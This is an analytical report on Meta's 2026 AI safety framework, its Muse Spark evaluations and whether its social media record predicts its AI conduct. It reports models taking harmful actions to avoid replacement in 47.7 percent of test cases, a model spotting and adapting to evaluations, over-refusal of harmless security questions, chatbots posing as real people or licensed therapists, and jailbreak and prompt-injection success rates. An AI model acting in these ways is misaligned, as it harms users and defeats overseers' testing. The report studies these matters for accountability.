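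The framework also gives safety oversight little independence. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, runs the division that builds the models, and he supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk. Employees will be able to report violations anonymously, but the reports will go to Wang, the director and Meta's internal governance staff. Meta will bring in outside experts only "where appropriate". By contrast, the FTC's 2020 privacy order gave Meta an outside assessor and compliance officers whom Zuckerberg can't dismiss. Zuckerberg's later plan to let independent directors approve the safety criteria would help, though they would not necessarily check each release.

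### What Meta added and loosened in 2026

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| Main test for a high or critical rating | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a disaster | Whether it could "substantially contribute" to one |
| Measure at high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Measure at critical risk | "Stop" | "Develop with mitigations" |
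| Officials responsible | Not named | Chief AI Officer; Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Safety reports | No set criteria | One for each frontier release |

The new test is stricter. Under the old wording, Meta could have argued that a model did not "uniquely" enable anything if a rival's model offered the same help. That argument is no longer enough to avoid a high rating.

The measures that follow from a rating are looser than before, though less so than the labels suggest. In the earlier version, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated", so it could already continue if it had adequate safeguards. The new version requires Meta to reduce the risk to moderate or lower before continuing, which could also mean stopping. But Meta no longer explicitly promises to stop, and it decides whether its own safeguards are good enough.

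Meta dated the new framework 7 April 2026 and announced it the next day, along with its safety work on Muse Spark, a model that it rated as high risk without safeguards. Under the old framework, the measure for that rating was "Do not release". The timing looks awkward, though it doesn't prove that Meta changed the rule to release Muse Spark, since the old test was different and might have produced a lower rating. But Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "more rigorous" and did not mention the softer measures, which appear in a change log on the last page of the published framework.

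Meta's new openness was only partly voluntary. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report on new frontier models and protect whistleblowers. Meta's new framework includes all three and goes further than the law in some respects, such as the detail it promises about test results.

### Muse Spark before and after safeguards

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long and dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after Meta announced the model. It covers the model in the form Meta offered at the time, as the chatbot behind Meta AI.

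| Domain | Key finding | Rating before safeguards | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Useful help with many steps that normally stop attackers | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cybersecurity | Completed none of 10 full network attacks | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Struggled to pursue a hidden goal alongside its main task | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

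For the most sensitive tests, Meta worked with Faculty, a British AI company, to write 44 tasks based on obstacles that would normally stop someone planning a chemical or biological attack. Meta gave the tasks to a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training. Experts wrote a scoring guide for each task, and an answer that earned at least half the points counted as "possibly enabling". Muse Spark reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological ones and 12 of 13 operational ones, such as planning and avoiding detection. The model had no internet access or other tools, so Meta treats these scores as a lower bound.

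An open-weight model that Meta did not name did about as well, with 8, 9 and 12. Meta could have used this to argue that Muse Spark added little danger, but it still gave Muse Spark a high risk rating and added safeguards.

With those safeguards in place, Meta AI refused 98 percent of BioTIER's 501 questions, all but about ten. It also refused more than 90 percent when tested with each of five common tricks for getting around refusals, far above Meta's minimum of 40 percent. Meta kept some other protections secret, including details of how it watches for users who repeatedly seek dangerous information.

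All five tricks were fixed templates, which is a weakness because a determined attacker would see what failed and try something else. When Meta tested Muse Spark with attacks that adapt like this, on a broader range of forbidden requests, they succeeded 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Those requests were not specifically about weapons, and the test left out the extra protections in Meta AI, so the figure can't be applied directly to the biology questions. But Meta lists adaptive attacks on its chemical and biological refusals as future work, so it had lowered its rating to moderate without publishing a test against the kind of attacker who matters most.

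Muse Spark was less capable than its rivals in cybersecurity. It solved 65.4 percent of the challenges in a standard hacking benchmark on the first attempt, against 93 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It completed 70 percent of isolated hacking steps but couldn't combine them into a full attack.

Meta's safeguards led Meta AI to refuse more harmless questions about computer security. Its faster mode refused 30.3 percent of them, while the underlying model refused 11 percent. Meta accepted this, which seems to count against the idea that it always puts use of its products first. But few people open Instagram to ask about computer security, so the refusals probably reduced use much less than, say, hiding like counts would.

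### A narrow pass and a model that noticed the tests

The most worrying result comes from a loss-of-control test called Agentic Misalignment, which gives a model invented office work and measures whether it will do something harmful, for instance to stop the company from replacing it. Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7 percent of cases. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 51.4 percent, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

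Meta's framework gives 50 percent as an example of the highest rate Meta would accept, so Muse Spark only just passed. Neither document shows whether Meta chose that limit before or after it saw the result. Either way, it is hard to see why a company would accept a rate near one half when two competitors had reached zero. Meta answers that Muse Spark lacked the skills to do much damage and that, as a chatbot, it could not yet act on its own in this way. That was a fair answer in April, but it would not cover a later product that could act on its own.

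Other tests were more favourable. Muse Spark stayed honest under pressure in 89.1 percent of cases on the MASK benchmark, where Meta's minimum is 40 percent. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes PropensityBench, which has 5,874 scenarios that tempt a model to take a dangerous shortcut, such as overriding an industrial safety warning. On that benchmark, Muse Spark was less inclined to do harm than other leading models. The two results conflict, which suggests that nobody can yet measure this tendency reliably.

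Muse Spark may also have behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that it recognised tests more often than any other model the group had examined. It often called a scenario an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should therefore be honest. In Meta's own tests, it said it might be in a test in 19.8 percent of samples from public benchmarks but only 2 percent from internal ones. Meta then looked for changes in behaviour and found them in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities. Meta conceded that a clever enough model could make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

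Meta put Apollo's finding on the first page of its report. By contrast, it kept its own research on teenagers private until Haugen leaked it. This comparison makes Meta look slightly better than it should, because admitting that a model notices tests is unlikely to drive users away, whereas the research on teenagers threatened Meta's main business.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Later assessments were narrower. In June Meta added a mode in which several agents work on a problem together. Meta repeated only the tests it thought more reasoning might affect, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). Because the chat mode had no tools for an attack, Meta assumed that the model's hacking ability had not changed. Refusals on BioTIER fell from 98 to 95.4 percent and honesty under pressure from 89.1 to 82.5 percent, but the ratings stayed the same.

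The next version, Muse Spark 1.1, could use tools, and Meta sold access to outside developers. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, Meta said it could no longer rule out high risk before safeguards in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology. In April, it had described a "substantial gap" between Muse Spark's hacking abilities and the dangerous level. Such ratings evidently go out of date within months. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta rated the risk from its small open-weight model as moderate or lower in all three domains, but two of the ratings were "inferred".

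Muse Wonder followed on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes it as a model that keeps working through obstacles on long tasks and remembers details about its users. Meta published the model card, a short summary of the model's abilities and risks, at launch, and Fried's *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that a fuller safety report would come later. Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta again could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and rated the remaining risk in all three domains as moderate or lower. The card lists false or biased answers, errors in long chains of reasoning and poor spatial reasoning as limitations, and recommends that a person confirm any action that can't be undone.

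Meta called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date" and said the full report would be available "soon". Its framework promises a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which is vague enough to let Meta release the model first. Customers could use the model from the first day, but outside experts had only a summary of the evidence for Meta's alignment claim. Because Meta hosts Muse Wonder itself, it can at least correct or withdraw the model if the full report reveals a problem.

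### The Llama 4 benchmark dispute

Meta has also faced a dispute over whether it reported a model's abilities honestly. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score that put one version second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That version was experimental and tuned for conversation, and people could not download it. Meta had mentioned this in small print, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules. The version people could download later ranked 32nd.

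Within two days of the release, Meta denied a more serious rumour, that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions, and nobody has shown that it did. But in January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit". LeCun had disagreed with Meta's new AI leaders, though this remark was about work done before those leaders took over.

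As with the proactive rate for hate speech, the number was accurate but gave many readers the wrong idea. The Muse Spark report has a milder version of the same problem. In its refusal tests, Meta compared its finished product, with every protection switched on, to rival models accessed through developer interfaces, which may lack the protections in those companies' own apps. Meta discloses this in the notes and labels each version it tested, which is an improvement on Llama 4. Even so, its claim to lead rivals on refusals is weaker than the charts make it look.

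### Chatbots, teenagers and private data

In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples mistaken and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. About two weeks after the article, Meta announced that it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. Meta corrected the rule quickly after Reuters asked about it, but staff had been able to read it for some time without anyone fixing it.

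Meta was more open about its use of AI conversations. On 1 October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose which posts and advertisements they saw. Someone who chatted about hiking, for example, might see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion and politics for advertising, and the change did not at first apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Elsewhere, people who used Meta AI could not opt out. Meta also trains models on these conversations, according to its answers in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*.

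Meta gave users 11 weeks' notice, so this case did not involve the deception behind the scandal over friends' data. The objection is about choice and incentives. People tell a chatbot things they would never post, and Meta now earns more when they disclose more, so it has a financial incentive to prolong these conversations, as it does to prolong the time people spend scrolling.

The risks are greater with Muse, the agent Meta introduced in September 2026, because it can act for its users. EPIC's *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* objects to how much data Muse collects. Meta had known since April that its model Muse Spark was weak in two areas that matter for an agent. In one test, Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.6 each disclosed most of the personal details they held in at least one setting where the details didn't belong, while GPT-5.4 rarely did so. Muse Spark was also easier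 than its main rivals to hijack with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. On one benchmark, such attacks worked 11.7 percent of the time, against 0.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta published both results and said they did not yet apply to Meta AI, which could not act through users' other accounts.

Meta did more work before it launched the agent. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explained its safeguards at length so that people could judge how far to trust it. But later that month, Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) carried a Reuters report that an outside researcher had found a flaw that could have let an attacker into the virtual computer where a user's agent works. Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays people who find such flaws, did work,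 because the researcher reported the flaw through it. But Meta had not told the public. According to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026), the flaw came to light through internal incident reports, and Meta moved to give users clearer warnings about the risk to their sensitive data.

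## How well the social media record predicts Meta's AI conduct

In 2023, someone who knew only Meta's social media record might have guessed that Meta would let its chatbots flirt with children, but probably not that it would publish more than 150 pages of safety tests on a single model. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief given new evidence, helps show how much the record should have changed their expectations.

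### From a record to a probability

In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Take the hypothesis that Meta is careless about AI risk, and suppose that 80 percent of careless firms and 30 percent of careful ones would have a record like Meta's. (These figures are invented.) The ratio is 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.67. Someone who at first thought Meta equally likely to be careless or careful would start with odds of 1 to 1 and end with odds of 2.67 to 1:

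2.67 ÷ (2.67 + 1) ≈ 73%

The answer depends heavily on how many careful firms would have the same record:

| Careful firms with such a record | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Meta is careless |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.67 | 73% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 70% | 1.14 | 53% |
| 80% | 1 | 50% |

In the last row the record is worthless as evidence, however bad it is, because careful firms would have it just as often.

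Harm to people on Meta's services is by itself weak evidence of the company's attitude to AI, because any company with more than three billion users will host some hate speech and some predators. Decisions such as the one in 2020 to leave teenagers' accounts public, against the advice of five teams, are better evidence because a careful company would seldom make them.

The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who first put the chance that Meta was careless at 20 percent would raise it only to 40 percent with the ratio of 2.67.

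Several of the episodes involve the same executives, the same years and sometimes the same leaked documents, so together they are stronger evidence than one episode but weaker than three independent ones. Applying the ratio of 2.67 once for each of three episodes would turn even odds into 19 to 1, or 95 percent, which is too high because it treats the episodes as independent.

### Companies that offend repeatedly

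Nobody has measured these ratios for AI developers. The closest substitute is research on whether companies that break one law go on to break others.

Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2017), in *Profiling*, collected US federal enforcement actions against 4,621 firms between 1994 and 2011 for violations involving product safety, competition, the treatment of workers and the environment. They ranked each firm against others in its industry, averaged its ranks over five years, and checked whether firms with worse records were more likely to misreport their accounts later. Firms with records one standard deviation worse than average were 12.5 percent more likely to have to restate their accounts, 11 percent more likely to face a class action by investors, and 25 percent more likely to face enforcement by the SEC.

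These are relative increases. If 4 in 100 firms with average records faced SEC enforcement (an invented figure), 5 in 100 firms with worse records would. Because enforcement is rare, a 25 percent increase in its probability multiplies the odds by about 1.25. If a bad record raised the odds of careless AI conduct by the same factor, it would raise a 50 percent probability to about 56 percent. A record two standard deviations worse than average would raise it to only about 61 percent, if the effect compounds.

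The study is relevant to Meta because it tests whether misconduct in one field predicts misconduct in a quite different one. *Non-Financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements* similarly reports that penalties for non-financial misconduct strongly predict later corrections to a firm's accounts. But pollution may predict false accounts better than social media harms predict Meta's conduct on AI and biological weapons, since a company can profit from both pollution and false accounts.

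*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed corporate offending over at least five years. A small group of companies usually commits a large share of the offences. Among 567 Dutch chemical companies, for example, the worst 11 percent committed 34 percent of the violations. In an American study of 3,385 firms, nearly 85 percent never or almost never offended. This suggests that a long record is unusual and therefore informative.

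However, the review also gives reasons to discount such a record. Larger companies generally offend more, though one study found that firms with more facilities had fewer violations per facility, despite having more in total. Inspectors also tend to return after finding a serious violation, and may then find others that they would have missed elsewhere. Meta is huge and closely watched, which partly explains the long list of cases against it.

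Several studies found that past offences predict future ones, but the result can depend on what a company is compared with. In a study of 55 paper, oil and steel companies, those with more workplace safety violations than their peers also tended to have more later. But when the researchers followed each company over time, violations tended to be followed by a decline in new ones. Meta could likewise be worse than its rivals but better than it used to be.

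Most of this research covers manufacturers and violations that an authority detected. It offers little evidence about decisions that are unwise but legal, such as lifting a ban on cosmetic-surgery filters or advertising a flattering benchmark score. Only one of the 33 studies compared what leads companies into different types of offence. The research therefore supports treating Meta's record as a warning, but a much weaker one than the 73 percent in the example would suggest.

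### Whether companies learn from their failures

A company can also become more careful because something went badly wrong. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), a study of organisations that launch rockets into orbit, found that they learned more from failed launches than from successful ones.

Meta's failures have often been gradual or disputed, which makes them easier to miss than a failed launch. According to a research summary in strategy+business, organisations learn poorly from near misses and may learn less from their failures if they look for scapegoats or shift the blame. Meta has often disputed criticism at first, and after the 2021 leak Zuckerberg wondered whether the company should study its harms so much.

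The evidence that organisations learn from failure is also uncertain. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* describes a test in which one of the standard statistical methods produced strong and significant evidence of "learning" in simulated organisations that had learned nothing. Some published findings may therefore be products of the method.

*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* reviews research on learning from failure and identifies those three conditions for it. Meta has had plenty of opportunity, and its data scientists clearly have the ability, since they often diagnosed a problem years before the company fixed it. Its motivation has been less reliable. The penalties of 2026 may have strengthened it, but *Pinpointing persistent polluters* found that in England, a fine after a company's first environmental offence did not predict whether it would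 offend again. Looking at punishment more generally, Kluin and colleagues found that some laws and sanctions apparently reduced later offences, while others had little effect.

### What has stayed the same and what has changed

Zuckerberg is the most obvious link between the old record and Meta's AI work. In a separate analysis of chief executives who had moved between firms, Kedia and colleagues found that they help spread a culture of breaking rules. A firm's own record still predicted misreporting after the researchers accounted for the chief executive. In another study that Kluin and colleagues reviewed, a change of chief executive, which Meta has never had, was associated with fewer offences.

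Advertising is still Meta's main source of income, and its AI assistant now helps it choose advertisements. Meta also still makes many decisions by metric, which can increase or reduce harm. Its engagement metric counted against removing downstream MSI more widely, whereas the metrics in its AI framework mostly measure danger. A threshold for dangerous abilities can force Meta to add safeguards if the company sets it strictly and doesn't loosen it when a model crosses it.

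Much of Meta's staff has changed. Alexandr Wang, who runs its AI division, wasn't there when Facebook made its decisions about Myanmar or teenagers' accounts. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) saw a shift in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after it reorganised its AI leadership. They also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other attempts to suppress dissent. If employees are afraid to speak up, the new leaders may repeat the company's earlier mistakes.

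The law has changed as well, but the financial threat to Meta is small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). Meta takes in that much revenue in less than three minutes. The law's disclosure requirements matter more, because much of the trouble in Meta's record came from outsiders not being able to see what its staff knew.

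### Harms that earn money and harms that don't

One plausible view is that the record predicts best where a harm raises Meta's revenue, and worst for catastrophic misuse, which earns nothing.

Meta's conduct so far fits this view fairly well. Its worst known AI decision concerned romantic conversations with children. By contrast, it rated Muse Spark as high risk before safeguards and then trained its assistant to refuse almost all of a set of dangerous biology questions. The institute's July 2026 grades show a similar pattern. Meta got a D- for current harms, below five of the eight other companies, but a C- for its safety framework, the fourth-best grade.

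That comparison is weaker than it looks because one reviewer justified the low grade partly by citing New Mexico's $375 million child safety verdict. The verdict concerns social media, so using the grade to confirm predictions based on the social media record would count the same evidence twice. Reviewers also found Meta's framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks, where it should do relatively well if the theory is right.

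Myanmar is another problem for the theory, because Facebook seems to have neglected the danger there rather than profited from it. Meta could neglect catastrophic AI risk in the same way, since catastrophes are rare, hard to picture and easy to put off preparing for.

It therefore seems better to ask what Meta would lose by taking a precaution than what it would gain from the harm. Meta would lose almost no users if its models refused questions about nerve agents, so it has little reason to resist that safeguard. Delaying a model by three months for better tests could lose it customers and prestige, even though it would earn nothing from the disaster the delay might prevent. On this view, the social media record is a poor guide to whether Meta will add safeguards against catastrophic misuse that barely affect its business, but a more useful guide to whether it will delay a model for testing.

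### Five predictions compared with Meta's conduct

The social media record suggests at least five predictions about AI:

| Prediction | Meta's AI conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta will publish figures that are accurate but flattering | It advertised a Llama 4 ranking earned by a version that people could not download | Borne out |
| It will launch consumer products before the safeguards are ready | Its rules allowed "romantic or sensual" chats with children until Reuters asked about them | Borne out |
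| It will weaken voluntary promises under pressure | Its 2026 framework dropped an explicit promise to stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk | Borne out |
| It will release its strongest models without serious safeguards against catastrophic misuse | It tested Muse Spark for such misuse and added safeguards before release | Contradicted so far |
| Its leaders will overrule safety staff to protect growth | No comparable set of internal documents about AI has become public | Untested |

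Anyone who draws up such a list in December 2026 already knows how the cases turned out, which makes three out of five less impressive than it looks. Forecasts written down in 2023 would be a fairer test.

The predictions also have to distinguish Meta from more careful companies, and the third barely does. According to the institute's summary, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger limits. Anthropic has the best overall grade in the index. If the most careful developers also retreat from these pledges, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and Meta's retreat is better evidence about competition in the industry than about Meta.

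Meta also isn't the only company to have launched chatbots with poor safeguards. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits alleging that their chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. Those suits concern what the chatbots did, but Meta's staff had approved written rules that permitted its own chatbots' conduct, which a careful company would be much less likely to do.

The flattering figures match the past more closely, since Meta had used its proactive rate for hate speech in much the same way. But the first page of its Muse Spark report included the awkward finding that the model often detected it was being tested. The fifth prediction matters most, because overruled warnings are the most damaging part of the social media record. The lack of evidence for it offers little reassurance, because the earlier cases emerged only through a leak and several lawsuits.

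Direct evidence like this should gradually replace the social media record. Suppose someone put the probability that Meta is careless at 73 percent based on that record alone, then judged its work on Muse Spark to be twice as likely from a careful company as from a careless one. The odds that Meta is careless would fall from 2.67:1 to 1.33:1, and the probability to 57 percent. Taking the chatbot rules into account would raise it again.

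### How outside ratings compare Meta with other developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI developers since 2024. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that Meta answered. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3. The table draws on Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* for the first edition and on the institute's July 2025 and December 2025 reports for the next two.

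| Edition | Meta's grade | Meta's score | Meta's rank | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | F | 0.65 | 6th of 6 | 2.13 |
| July 2025 | D | 1.06 | 5th of 7 | 2.64 |
| December 2025 | D | 1.10 | 6th of 8 | 2.67 |
| July 2026 | D+ | 1.32 | 4th of 9 | 2.66 |

Meta's score has doubled, but Anthropic's has also risen, and the gap between them has narrowed only from 1.48 to 1.34 points. The institute has also changed its indicators and some of its reviewers, which may explain part of Meta's rise. Another part reflects a change at Meta, which had no published safety framework in 2024 and now has a fairly detailed one.

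xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades in July 2026. DeepSeek and Mistral have never run a large social network, yet they scored far below Meta. xAI is a less clear case because it merged with the social network X in 2025. Google owns YouTube and lost the Los Angeles case alongside Meta, but its AI division came third. A bad social media record is evidently neither necessary for a poor grade nor enough to guarantee one. However, nine companies are too few to measure the relationship, and a company can fail because it publishes little rather than because it takes more risks.

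Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This may lower every company's grade without changing the ranking much. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards. Any such penalty could also lower Meta's grade, since Meta publishes some of its models.

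A second rating puts Meta in the same place for different reasons. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked for the research group SaferAI, scored 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta's earlier framework got 21 percent, behind Anthropic with 34, OpenAI with 33 and G42, an Emirati company, with 24. It scored highest on working out how a disaster might happen, but got only 15 percent for governance, below the median of 20. Meta was thus better at describing dangers than at giving anyone the independence to stop a launch, and its social media record shows the same lack of independence throughout.

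This rating covers only what companies promise, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may not keep its promises. They cite another assessment, by AI Lab Watch, that covered a wider range of conduct and in which Meta scored 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent.

Meta does worse still on openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers on how much they disclose about their models, including the training data, computing power and effects on users. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, or about half. Among the six companies rated in every edition, Meta dropped from first in 2023 to last in 2025. The indicators had changed and the average score also fell, from 58 to 40, but Meta's fell much more. Meta published a long report on Muse Spark four months after the index, which may improve its next score.

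## Whether critics use the record fairly

Meta's social media record is a moderate warning about its AI conduct, so whether critics use it fairly depends on what they conclude from it. Some say only that outsiders should check Meta's statements about AI. Others say nobody should trust the company with AI, and a few say it is heading for a catastrophe.

### What the critics want

The privacy group EPIC has published the fullest version of the argument. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) start with Meta's record on Cambridge Analytica, teenagers and Myanmar, and predict that the company "will consistently put profit over safety". They want the law to make companies assess the risks of new products, publish the assessments and let independent experts examine them.

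Much of the critics' evidence concerns AI itself. Many users didn't realise that Meta AI was showing their questions, including some about rashes and court cases, on a public feed. Chatbots that users had created on Meta's platform claimed to be licensed therapists and gave invented licence numbers. One of Meta's own chatbots, "Big Sis Billie", told a man with cognitive difficulties that it was a real person. It proposed meeting him in New York, and he died after a fall on the way there.

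US senators have mostly written to Meta about chatbots and children. Hawley (2025) called the harms "the predictable result of the same playbook" that many companies had used for social media, and demanded Meta's internal research. Markey (2025) wants Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots until it can show the chatbots are safe. A bipartisan group asked the company to stop targeting ads at minors and to spend more on studying how chatbots affect children's development (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*).

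Haugen blames Zuckerberg's circumstances more than his character. "It's not that Mark is evil," she told Connor in *Facebook whistleblower*. She explained that anyone can test a mug for lead, but Meta was the first company to sell an intangible, personalised product on a huge scale, and society has not yet worked out how to govern such products. Unless those conditions change, she expects him to keep making bad decisions. She fears many of the same problems will recur with AI "friends". WKNO's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026) reports that she sees support for whistleblowers as the best way to rein in AI.

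Béjar makes a narrower charge. In 2021 Zuckerberg wrote that it was "just not true" that Meta put profit ahead of safety. Béjar told the court in Oakland that the denial was "not an accurate statement", according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute hardly used the social media record when it responded to Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay on AI. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, asked what made Meta "or anyone" think they could control something far more capable than themselves. His evidence was that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development.

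### How much evidence each conclusion needs

Of the critics' demands, outside checking of Meta's safety claims requires the least evidence from its record. If, hypothetically, nine in ten of those claims were accurate, outsiders would still have to check all ten to find the inaccurate one. Zuckerberg's misstatements to Congress about moderation are enough to justify checking, and the New Mexico jury's finding that Meta misled people strengthens the case, if it survives appeal. The same argument applies to Meta's rivals, since outsiders can't see inside those companies either.

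A regulator or parent deciding whether to distrust Meta has to ask whether it is less reliable than other developers, and on which subjects. Its social media record is a good reason to distrust its assurances about teenagers and chatbots, but a weaker reason to dismiss its tests of whether its models have dangerous knowledge of biology.

The record can't do much to establish that Meta will cause a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that Meta is careless about severe risks, a 10 percent chance that its carelessness then lets a truly dangerous model out, and a 10 percent chance that the model then causes mass harm despite everyone else's defences. (All three figures are invented.) The chance of a catastrophe by this route is

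0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.7%

The social media record mainly affects the 70 percent. Even if it proved beyond doubt that Meta was careless, the result would rise only to 1 percent. That would still be alarming, but most of the evidence for it would have to come from what the models can do and how well the world can defend itself. Coffey, a Substack writer, leaves out that evidence. He lists Facebook's fines and hearings, then concludes that readers can "easily see" Zuckerberg "steamrolling towards uncontrollable AI superintelligence".

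### Where critics go too far

Myanmar is the episode that critics most often exaggerate. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji write that Meta "admitted that it facilitated the violence and ethnic cleansing" by refusing to moderate responsibly. Facebook made a serious but narrower admission. It said it had done too little to stop people from using its service to incite violence, but not that it had refused to act or that its service had contributed to ethnic cleansing. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also write that Meta released personal data "for voter profiling". Facebook released the data to an app developer, who sold it for that purpose against Facebook's rules.

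Cadwalladr (2026), who reported on the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2018, goes further. In *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’*, she wrote in October 2026 that Zuckerberg had enjoyed "total impunity" and that nobody had been held to account for the scandal. But eleven days earlier, a jury had found against Meta in a case that grew out of it, and six weeks earlier the company had agreed to pay the states up to $17.1 billion over harm to teenagers. Her criticism is fairer when applied to Zuckerberg himself, who has kept his job and his control of the company. She also says the United Nations found that he played a "determining role" in stirring up genocide. That phrase dates from March 2018, and the UN mission's full report later that year used the milder word "significant".

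Other critics present allegations as findings. In February 2026 a group of senators asked why Meta had delayed protections for young users "even after it knew of the grave risks", according to the Office of Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz Lead Letter Demanding Answers From Meta* (2026). Their source was a court filing. The internal documents quoted in the school districts' brief make the charge plausible for contact from strangers, but no court had then ruled on what Meta knew. The settlement with the states has caused similar confusion. Bansal and Hendrix quote a lawyer at the children's advocacy group Fairplay who said that by asking the court to approve the new protections, "Meta admits" that law enforcers can regulate its design. But Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and it could agree to the protections without conceding that a court could have imposed them.

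Markey warned Zuckerberg in September 2023 that Meta was "rushing out a product prematurely" without considering the effects on young people, almost two years before Reuters revealed the rules on "romantic or sensual" chats. His warning makes hindsight less of a problem, because a forecast deserves more credit than a list of scandals drawn up afterwards. But it was only one forecast, and Markey overreaches when he concludes that Meta "fundamentally has no regard for child safety". Meta did make teenagers' accounts private, which shows some regard, even though it acted late.

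Some of the fairest accounts come from former Meta employees. Haugen told El País in June 2026 that for about two years after her leak, Meta seemed to have got the message: "They hired a lot of people and built a lot of systems." In her view, it changed course after Elon Musk cut safety staff at X and suffered no consequences. Austin (2026), in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, credits Zuckerberg with investing in teams for responsible technology, including the civil rights team that Austin led, then describes how layoffs shrank them. These concessions make their criticism more useful because they suggest what might lead Meta to behave better again.

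EPIC, by contrast, gives Meta no credit in its article. It treats Meta's promise to limit AI that could help someone make biological weapons as proof that the company guards only against risks to "its bottom-line". If safeguards count against Meta as much as their absence does, nothing the company did could change EPIC's verdict. EPIC's more specific complaint, that Meta's framework leaves out harm to children, is fair.

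It also says, citing press reports based on employees' accounts, that Zuckerberg largely ignored staff who objected to letting minors use chatbots capable of romantic and sexual role-play. This charge deserves more attention than the old scandals. If it is true, he did with AI much what he had done with the cosmetic-surgery filters. Employees' accounts are weaker evidence than the emails about those filters, but they directly concern Meta's AI.

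### Meta's defence and the 2026 essay

Meta can point out that the 2026 verdicts concern social media, and that it is contesting the largest. It can also show a long list of safeguards. Its lawyer Paul Schmidt told the Oakland jury that children's mental health is something "Meta takes seriously and tries to act on". *Meta defends its child safety efforts* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) traces the list back to 2016, when Instagram let users filter offensive comments. Instagram later added warnings for people about to post something hurtful, and help for people who search for suicide or eating disorders. The early measures came years before Haugen's leak and the states' lawsuits.

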